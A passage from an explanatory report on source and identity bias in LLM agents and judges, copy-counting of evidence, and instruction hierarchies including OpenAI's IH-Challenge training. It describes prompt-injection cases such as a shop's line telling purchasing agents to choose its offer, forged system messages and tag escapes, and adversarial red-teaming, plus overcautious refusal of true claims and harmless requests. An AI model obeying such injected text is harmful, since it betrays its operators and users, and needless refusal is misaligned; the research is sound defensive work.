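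Agents also change their answers without seeing a peer's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents in debates with agents that only reconsidered their own answers. On mathematics questions, GPT-4o changed its answer 46.6% of the time under self-reflection alone, while its rate of strict conformity to peers was 28.7%. Some apparent deference may therefore be instability. The identity bias coefficient should exclude part of this instability because it subtracts the gap measured without labels, but raw conformity figures include it.

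### More rounds, more peers and mixed teams

First-round results understate the effect of the labels in a longer debate. Choi and colleagues found that the coefficient rose in the second round, when agents were responding to answers the labels had already influenced.

By contrast, the coefficient for Qwen2.5 7B fell on all four question sets when four peers disagreed instead of one, even though the paper's main text warns that bias can compound as the number of peers grows. The result and the warning may refer to different things. If an agent gives every answer the same weight, four opposing peers still outweigh it by four to one. Their combined influence grows with their number, and removing the labels would not change that.

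The researchers also tried mixed teams by giving copies of one model different roles, such as doctor, programmer and psychologist. The coefficient fell from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, and fell less for the two other models they tested. Because all the agents ran on the same model, this is weak evidence about teams that combine models from different companies.

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), teams of three agents scored political statements on scales from −2 to +2, read each other's scores and reasoning, and revised their own scores. Each team had either three copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2) or one copy of each. Dietrich measured how far the agents moved towards their peers' average. Hiding model names in the exchange between agents changed this movement by less than 0.02 points. Hiding the name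 of a separate fact-checking model as well reduced the movement by 0.03 to 0.09 points in the single-model teams and increased it by 0.03 points in the mixed team.

Dietrich's data are too noisy to support the conclusion that hiding names in only one place can conceal a bias because the effects of names in different places cancel each other out. None of the differences was statistically significant, and when Dietrich ran the Gemini team twice with all names visible, the two results differed by 0.06, which is more than the effect of hiding its names. The agents could also still tell which scores were their own, so the experiment tested the effect of a model's name rather than the distinction between self and peer that Choi and colleagues tested.

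*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from anonymity in a more practical task. One agent planned how to clean up a table of data, and another criticised the plan. Replacing their role labels with neutral ones raised the quality score by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner often accepted criticisms that the critic had made up, and this persisted across 18 combinations of prompts. The main problem was that the planner didn't check criticism, whoever it came from. It worked better to let the critic run code to test its objections, and to tell the planner to act only on objections that cited evidence.

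Labels can also make agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This fell to 6.9% when the peers were labelled as members of another model family. It rose to 16.4% when they were labelled as members of the model's own family, although that increase was not statistically significant. Even meaningless group labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

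It is good that these models resisted a wrong majority, but they did so because of the label rather than by checking the answer more carefully, and would presumably discount a right answer too. A variation of the experiment supports this. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one peer from another group gave the right answer, 21.4% of the time compared with 16.7% without the dissenter. If the second agent in the lamp case ran on another company's model, a label revealing this could make its advice less effective, or even counterproductive.

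Asking the models to reason step by step halved their conformity to the unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. But this isn't a general solution, because the debating agents in Choi and colleagues' study were also told to reason step by step, and the labels still influenced them strongly.

### When one model grades another

Labels affect models that judge answers as well as those that debate them, often in the opposite direction. Judging might still make a model more impartial, because it doesn't have to defend or revise an answer of its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then grade selections on a seven-point scale. Because every model chose from the same prewritten sentences,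 no judge could recognise its own writing style.

The researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own" or from "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own", regardless of who had really chosen them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. Compared with grading without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and barely changed the rest, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

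So a label that makes debating agents defer to a peer can make judges favour themselves. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Debating agents are asked to consider other opinions and update their responses, which sounds like an invitation to change, while judges only have to give a score. The models may also matter, since the debate study used older and mostly smaller ones. Giving both tasks to the same models would show whether the instructions or the models matter more.

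Real model names also let reputation influence judgements. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write and judge 30 blog posts with true names, false names or none. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, and 18.5% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Gemini seemed to be biased against its own name, choosing its own posts 45.3% of the time without names but only 11.3% with true names. Scores for specific qualities, such as coherence, changed by at most 12 percentage points, much less than these votes. The study used only ten topics, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a simple preference for one's own work can't explain Gemini's votes.

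Newer models reacted much less to names in a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each ranked eight answers to doctors' questions. Even with names hidden, judges placed their own model's answer 1.22 positions higher on average than other judges did. Showing the names reduced this gap by only 0.09 positions. A version name may also be a weaker cue than the words "your own", since a model may not know which version it is.

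Margalit and colleagues likewise found that visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. An average over many models can therefore hide large effects on individual models.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of the label alone by taking two summaries from the same model and labelling one as a language model's work and the other as an older machine-learning system's. With the study's basic prompt, the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of verdicts across five open models towards the summary with the favoured label.

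Labels outside the prompt's wording can also affect judgement. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), model judges scored identical texts differently when only the author label in the file name changed. They slightly but consistently preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as written by language models, and often showed a larger preference that varied with the text and the judge. The paper recommends scrambling all such metadata before a model evaluates a document. In the lamp case, a harness that removed the second agent's name from its assessment would also have to rename the file.

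## What is lost when the source is hidden, and can it be hidden completely?

A harness that removes every name also removes what the agent could have inferred from the names. The purchasing agent can read Tarnlight's price on the offer page, but it has only the shop's promise that the order will arrive on time. That promise is more credible if the shop usually keeps its promises.

### When a source is evidence

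Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the difference. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 90% chance is 9 to 1 and a 50% chance is even. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, whichever answer is the right one. When the source says yes, the reader should multiply the odds of yes by

r / (1 − r)

When a source that is right 90% of the time makes a claim, the reader should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9, which moves a reader who starts at 50% to 90%. If the source is right half the time, the multiplier is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. A source's name is useful evidence if it helps the reader estimate how often the source is right. Deference bias means multiplying the odds by more or less than that rate justifies.

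Sometimes the reader can also check the answer. Suppose the check is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the source's. If the odds start even, the check alone raises them to 99 to 1. If the 90% source agrees with the check, the odds rise to 891 to 1, or 99.9%. If the source disagrees, they fall to 11 to 1, or about 92%. If the check couldn't fail, the source would add nothing, which is why a computer-verified proof is equally good whoever wrote it.

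If a name only stands in for missing information, its influence should disappear once the reader has that information. In Song and colleagues' experiment with missing prices, the models' preferences persisted when both listings showed the same price, so the models weren't using the name only to guess the price.

A reader usually has to estimate r. Schuster and colleagues use Fogg and Tseng's 1999 distinction between *presumed* credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a type of source, and *reputed* credibility, which rests on what others report about the source. To signal reputation, Schuster and colleagues gave fictional newspapers a circulation figure and fictional social media users a number of followers. All thirteen models tended to side with the more popular source, although popularity is fairly weak evidence of accuracy and followers are easy to buy.

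### Three sources or one source three times

Suppose three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all say that Osko delivers late. Each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so even odds become about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If one source made the claim and the other two copied it, only the first report counts, and the probability is 70%.

Two agreeing reports can have identical text whether their sources are independent or one copied the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases. The correct probability that the reports are true is 84.5% with independent sources and 70% with copying, so any single answer is wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one case. With three reports, this minimum error is about 11 points.

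A reader could compromise by estimating how often reports are copies. If half of all such trios come from one source, the best estimate after three matching reports is 76%. This is closer to 70% than to 93% because agreement makes copying more likely. Copies always agree, while three independent sources of this quality agree only 37% of the time. The 76% estimate is right on average, but too high for every copied trio and far too low for every independent one.

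An attacker can also change the average by posting the same claim many times. In computer security, creating many identities to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. Bara applies this idea to evidence and calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already received. Such a report can be honest, as when a second newspaper reprints an agency story.

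Removing all source labels makes the attack easier, because the attacker no longer needs several names. Pseudonyms would restore some protection. If all three reports carry the label "Source 1", the reader can count them once without learning who Source 1 is. But an attacker with three accounts would get three pseudonyms, as would three newspapers that reprint the same story, so in those cases the reader needs provenance.

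Even provenance doesn't settle how much a report should count, because two reports can share a source without being copies. Two analysts may read the same accounts and make different mistakes. In Bara's model, the source has an error with variance σ², and each of m readers adds an independent error with variance ν². The precision of their combined estimate, which is the inverse of its variance, is

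J = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

Adding readers shrinks only the second term, because averaging can cancel the readers' own mistakes but not the error in the accounts. Similarly, Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued in 2004 that a larger jury need not come close to certainty if all jurors rely on the same evidence, because that evidence may be misleading.

Bara tested the model with a small language model that read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimated their revenue. One method of combining the estimates treated every report as independent. Its 95% intervals contained the true figure 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. A method that accounted for the shared memo stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, both methods reached 93%, so the number of reports alone did not cause the drop.

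The readers' mistakes were also strongly correlated (about 0.72), probably because every reader was the same model. In the lamp case, if the purchasing agent and the second agent run on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they read different pages.

### Do models discount copies?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019) showed in experiments that people often count the same information twice when it reaches them by several routes. Language models have many chances to make the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

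They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no knowledge of these people, so they could judge the claims only by the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
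| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%. Giving each outlet a pseudonym would therefore protect Llama from simple repetition but protect phi4 much less.

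Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0% is an overcorrection, although it looks like the most careful result. Three copies of a report are at least as good evidence as one, and Gemini accepted 64% of the claims when it saw only one. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note led Gemini to reject true claims as well. When the researchers let it answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report. This is more sensible, and suggests that part of the problem is forcing a model to choose between true and false.

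Other tests of repetition had mixed results. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly discounted exact repeats. But a claim about a message's source changed how much weight the message received, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh distinct supporting documents. An attacker would therefore do better to reword each copy and attribute it to a different source.

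Some newer models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly when they know how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models problems with two sources and three reports from each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied how much reports from the same source shared errors, and the prompt gave this and everything else needed to calculate the answer.

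Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are separate, and as one if they are copies. At the two levels of partly shared error in between, the correct weights are 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both to within 0.002. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies a weight of 2.9, almost as much as three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability.

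Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But when the errors were separate, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, so their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore make a model less accurate if it was already counting correctly.

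Real documents don't usually state how far their errors overlap, and a model that can identify their origin may still fail to use that information. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several. They showed GPT-5.5 a paper on a treatment for migraine, asthma or kidney disease and asked which of two others came from an independent trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts for each treatment. In separate calls, they added a second paper from the *same* trial to the evidence and asked the model to assess a claim about the treatment. It marked the second paper as independent support in all five attempts for each treatment.

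In two later cases, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. In both cases, the error fell from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The test covers only a few treatments, and repeating a call mostly shows that the model's answer is stable. Even so, the result suggests that an agent needs both the provenance and an instruction to use it.

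The harness can also remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and kept one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, but it also lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Llama improved by a similar amount on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

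Reworded copies are harder to find. When three models rewrote 200 articles each, software that compares wording linked none of the rewrites to their originals. A test based on names worked better, because a rewritten article mentions few people, places or organisations that the original lacks. However, that test recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source in the ordinary way. Neither test would catch sources that agree on a lie without copying one another.

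*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) distinguishes whether a source is right from whether two reports are separate observations, two questions that are easy to confuse. A reader who mistakes a copy for a new observation counts the same evidence twice, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses evidence. An excellent reputation answers only the first question, since one reliable newspaper may be repeating another.

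### Experts and track records

Hiding names could also stop an agent from adopting the answer of a better-informed peer. Choi and colleagues studied medical debates between copies of Qwen2.5 7B playing different roles. With labels, agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and a general assistant's in 64%. Without labels, these figures fell by about a third, to 35% and 43%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymity did no real harm to the use of expertise, but their experiment is a weak test of this because the doctor had no more expertise than the assistant. Both roles ran on the same model and were right about 80% of the time when answering alone, so there was no reason to prefer the doctor. The samples may also have been very small, since the percentages match 12 and then 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and then 6 out of 14 for the assistant. A proper test would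 need one agent that is more accurate than the other, and the researchers leave larger gaps in expertise to future work.

Search systems can use a source's reliability directly when ranking documents. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that finds health documents and gives the highest-ranked ones to a model. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers score 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, documents of unknown origin 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

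These scores can easily outweigh relevance. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 gets 0.45 overall, while a less relevant journal article with a similarity of 0.50 gets 0.475. The scores are the designers' assumptions, and the paper does not present them as the best possible. If the system didn't know the source types, every document would get the "unknown" score of 0.35, and the order would depend on similarity alone. The scale also gives publishers of AI-generated pages a small reason to hide that the pages are AI-generated, since "unknown" scores higher.

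A score for a whole type of source also can't separate a good blog from a bad one. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead gives each source its own score, which rises or falls with users' feedback on the answers. A second score tracks whether the model used the source's documents, so that the first doesn't fall because of an answer the source had no part in. To build up these scores, the system has to recognise a source when it returns, which a permanent pseudonym would allow but a label that changes with every request would not.

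### What happened when people hid names

Employers and journals have tried hiding names for much longer than AI developers have. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates a trial run by France's public employment service. Firms that chose to take part received either anonymous or ordinary résumés at random. The trial covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*.

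The policy was meant to help minority candidates, but it lowered their chances of getting an interview. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that the chances for candidates of foreign origin or from deprived areas fell from 1 in 10 with ordinary résumés to 1 in 22 with anonymous ones. For everyone else, they rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 2.5 to about 12 percentage points.

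Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that, because firms volunteered, the trial may have attracted those that already treated minority candidates well, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. The second is that anonymity removed context. An employer may judge a gap in someone's work history less harshly if the name and address suggest that the candidate faces a difficult job market, but can't make that allowance when those details are hidden.

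The second explanation complicates the Bayesian account above, which treated the source and the content as separate pieces of evidence. In this explanation, the source changes what the content means. The same can be true for an agent. A short product description might be a warning sign from a large retailer but normal from a two-person workshop, and an agent that doesn't know the source has to judge both by the same standard.

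The first explanation limits how far the result applies. Among firms that discriminate against minority candidates, hiding names could well work as intended. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reviews trials in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and concludes that anonymity can widen access to jobs but can't prevent every form of discrimination. The French government abandoned its policy in 2015.

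A peer review experiment that Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported in 2017 gave a result in the other direction. Four people reviewed each paper at a computer science conference, and only two of the four could see the authors' names and institutions. Reviewers who could see this information were more likely than the others to recommend acceptance for papers by famous authors (the odds were 1.63 times as high), from top universities (1.58 times) and from top companies (2.10 times).

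The experiment doesn't show which reviewers were right, because it had no independent measure of the papers' quality. A reviewer can check an argument on the page but usually has to trust that the authors ran their experiments properly, and a good track record is some evidence that they did. It would be surprising if a track record justified doubling the odds for a company's paper, but the study can't rule it out.

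### Recognising an author without a name

All of this assumes that removing a name hides the author. In live search, removing names and addresses only partly removed the models' preference for certain sites. Writing style can also reveal the author. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse 55 political statements five times each under the same instructions. He then removed identifying names from the prompts and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B which of the four models had written each analysis.

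Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the author correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 40 labelled examples, it was right 99.6% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 39% with them. Recognising an author doesn't require a large model, though. Dietrich trained a classifier with only 220 million parameters, and it scored 0.98 out of 1 on new statements, even with a fifth option for texts by unfamiliar models. About 440 training texts were enough for most of this performance.

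Some clues were quite obvious. GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and an earlier study found that Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them. Claude recognised 79% of its own texts but 97% of Gemini's, so its success doesn't seem to depend on a special ability to recognise its own writing.

The task made recognition easier than usual. All the texts had the same purpose, Claude had only four authors to choose from, and Dietrich asked directly who wrote each text. A model that can identify an author when asked won't necessarily do so while judging an argument, so the result shows that style can reveal an author, but not how much that affects judgements.

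Blind grading gives some evidence that authorship affects judgements. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' medical study favoured their own model's answers even when names were hidden. They may have recognised those answers, but a model may also prefer answers that resemble what it would have written, because they put the same points first or emphasise the same details. Hiding the author can't remove that preference, because it is for the text itself.

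Models may also prefer one another's writing. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper on "AI–AI bias", Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model the other. The models tended to choose the option that a language model had described. Human raters preferred these descriptions less strongly, so better writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the lamp case, Tarnlight could lose a sale because its owner wrote the product page by hand, even if every name were hidden.

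Dietrich argues that hiding authors completely would require paraphrasing their texts. That would remove a phrase like "not verifiable as stated", but the paraphrasing model might also drop a detail or correct a mistake, so that the judge no longer assesses what the author wrote. The model would also give every text its own style, which a judge from the same model family might favour. Paraphrasing could also hide copying, since rewriting defeated the wording comparison in the news experiment. A harness that paraphrases texts would therefore need to look for copies first and pass on what it finds.

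## How are models trained to obey some sources over others?

Even when a shop's name is hidden, an agent still has to decide whether to follow instructions in the shop's text. Developers train models to make this decision using an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. The usual ranking, from highest to lowest, is system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool output.

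### The hierarchy as a procedure

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the possible responses. Let B₀ be the set of everything the model could reply or do. The instructions from each role define another set, C, which contains the responses that would satisfy them. The procedure goes down the ranks and, at each rank i, keeps the responses that satisfy that role too, as long as there are any:

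B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if the two sets have a response in common

B_i = B_(i−1), if they have none

In the lamp order, it runs like this:

1. The system message contains OpenAI's general rules, which rule out nothing that matters here.
2. The developer message leaves orders that cost at most €3,500, with payment after delivery.
3. The manager's message leaves orders for sixty lamps that arrive by the end of the month. There are three: the marketplace's at €3,480, Osko's at €3,300 and Tarnlight's at €2,940.
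4. The tool output includes Osko's line, which tells purchasing agents to choose its offer. One of the three remaining orders satisfies it, so the procedure keeps that one and drops the other two.

Osko wins the sale without overriding anyone's instructions. If the manager had asked for the cheapest suitable offer, only Tarnlight's order would have survived the third step. Osko's line would then have had no overlap with the remaining set, so the procedure would have ignored it. The manager presumably wanted a good price, but the procedure uses only the constraints it is given.

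The formula can also discard more than it is meant to. Suppose the manager asks for sixty lamps and for payment in advance, and the operator's rules exclude every response that does both. Read literally, the formula then throws out the manager's whole message, including the request for lamps. Guo and colleagues explain the rule as ignoring the *conflicting* instructions, which makes more sense but requires first splitting each message into separate instructions.

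Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy for language models in 2024, with three ranks: system, user and tool. They compared an ordinary model to a computer that runs every program in "kernel mode", with full control of the machine. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between the ranks. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) traces the idea of such a hierarchy to Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on computer security, in which data of low integrity must not alter anything of higher integrity.

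### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's version of the hierarchy is the "chain of command" in its *Model Spec*. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI asks the model to work out which instructions apply in three steps:

1. Collect the candidates: every instruction in the *Model Spec* itself, and every instruction in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each candidate the authority level of the section or message it comes from.
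3. Discard any candidate that conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.

Tool output has no authority by default, so the first step removes Osko's line. If the line got past that step, the third would probably remove it, because a manager who asks for lamps implicitly wants a sensible purchase.

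The levels don't map exactly onto the roles. The top level, "root", is a set of fixed rules that even OpenAI's own system messages can't override. OpenAI separated it from the system level in September 2025. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The level below user, "guidelines", consists of defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is allowed.

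An agent can't do its job if it ignores every instruction in tool output. To buy the lamps, the purchasing agent has to follow the checkout page's instructions about where to enter the delivery address. OpenAI deals with this through delegation. In one of its examples, a developer pastes a customer's preferences into a quoted block and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include ending each reply with a thank-you line, which the model should do, and giving the customer whatever shipping discounts they want, which it should refuse.

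Users can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle such implicit delegation. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user may have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and say so in its final answer.

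OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on this value contains an updated chain of command and new guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. The changes are probably modest, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

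### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic sets out the equivalent for its Claude models in a January 2026 document it calls a constitution. Anthropic names three "principals" whose wishes Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build applications, and the users. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter on an unofficial website about the constitution, puts Anthropic at the top and describes each principal as needing a different kind of treatment and trust.

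Both companies rank themselves above other sources, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, which suggests a looser ordering than OpenAI's three steps. It accepts that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also says firm rules are better in some conditions, including when their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Prompt injection seems to fit that condition well, because attackers would write persuasive arguments into web pages if doing so could sometimes get the model to follow their instructions.

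The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's advice on delegated authority also relies on context and common sense. But the strict part of a hierarchy has the practical advantage that a program can test whether a model obeyed it.

### Training on conflicts: IH-Challenge

A written ranking of sources has no effect until a model learns to follow it, and good training examples are hard to make. If a model breaks its operator's rule during a difficult task, it may have misjudged the ranking or failed at the task itself. If another model grades the replies, the trained model may learn to fool the grader. A model can also seem very obedient by refusing almost everything.

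Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, to avoid these problems. Each task has a rule from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The rule might be to include the word "kiwi", to answer in valid JSON (a standard data format), or never to reveal a certain PIN. These rules are easy to follow, so a failure almost always means that the model obeyed the lower-ranking message instead. The program checks only the high-ranking rule, so it works whatever an attacker puts in the slot. They left out anything a program can't judge objectively, such as whether an answer is harmful.

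Some tasks have one such rule, and others combine two to six. In another group of tasks, the model must find a piece of information in a specified message, such as the last city mentioned, and print it in a fixed format.

In the remaining tasks, which penalize needless refusal, the lower-ranking message makes a harmless request that looks forbidden. For example, the rule may state that the password is "harmony" and that it isn't confidential. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees the word "password" fails this task.

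During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails writes the messages that go in the slot. It reads the rule and proposes a message. A tool then inserts the message into the task, runs the current version of the model being trained, and reports whether the reply passed the check. The attacker revises its message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts, and its final version becomes the training example. The model being trained writes several replies to this example, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. The attacker isn't trained, but its messages get harder over time because it tests them against a model that is improving.

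Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. In the table, "robustness" means how often a reply followed the higher-ranking instruction when a lower-ranking one conflicted with it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
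| Robustness on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Surprisingly, practice with kiwis and PINs makes a model safer. OpenAI attributes this to a weakness shared by harmful requests, attempts to extract private information and prompt injections, which all exploit the fact that the model may follow the wrong instruction. If the system prompt contains a safety policy, a harmful request is another low-ranking message that conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

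Results differed from the average depending on which instructions conflicted. On OpenAI's internal tests, robustness rose from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted.

The human attackers provide the most convincing evidence, because they could keep adjusting their messages. OpenAI used 127 remote workers and usually offered $510 for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who succeeded. With untrained GPT-5-Mini, they succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks, after an average of 33 attempts per task. With the trained model, they succeeded in 11.7%, despite averaging 52 attempts. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

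The researchers also froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually. The perfect score on the internal injection test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. The output check slowed this attacker too.

The tasks that punish refusal were essential, though robustness scores alone would have favored leaving them out. Without them, the trained model was slightly more robust (95.7% compared with 94.1%) and scored higher on safety. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

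With all the tasks included, performance fell only slightly. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but chat quality dropped noticeably, and a company whose users mostly want a pleasant assistant might not accept that.

Osko's line would test something different. In the tasks with a conflict, the lower-ranking message is meant to make the model break an explicit rule, and the program checks whether the model kept to it. Following Osko's line would break no explicit rule, so an agent could pass every one of these tasks and still buy from Osko. The prompt-injection tests come closer, because they measure whether a model ignores instructions in tool output. But the attacks in OpenAI's internal test are meant to trigger harmful actions, such as sending malicious emails. A nudge towards one of three decent lamps is less conspicuous, and we can't tell from the results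 how often the trained model would resist it.

### Making a text's origin easier to see

A model can apply a ranking only if it can tell where each source's text begins and ends. The simplest way to help it is careful formatting. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in a dedicated block for untrusted content if one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON, XML or YAML.

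In XML, a closing tag marks the end of a block, so if Osko's page contains a copy of that tag, everything after it may appear to come from the developer. To prevent this, the harness has to "escape" the page by replacing the characters that make up tags with harmless codes. Some attackers try to forge a whole role. One test in IH-Challenge inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority, and training on the dataset made GPT-5-Mini much better at resisting this attack.

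*Spotlighting*, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a way to mark untrusted text. One variant replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, which marks the whole text instead of only its beginning and end. This needs no training because the developer can explain the character in the prompt.

Another easy method is to repeat the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. After IH-Challenge training, such prompts and checks were mostly no longer worthwhile, because small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some made the model less robust.

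StruQ and SecAlign, both from 2025, combine markers with training. StruQ separates a prompt into instructions and data with special tokens and trains the model to respect the boundary. SecAlign uses direct preference optimization, the method from the Kelto experiment, on prompts whose data contains an injected instruction. It trains the model to prefer an answer that carries out the original task over one that obeys the injection. Bolliger and Jäger report that the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers was 2.8 times as large after SecAlign as after ordinary training on the preferred answers alone.

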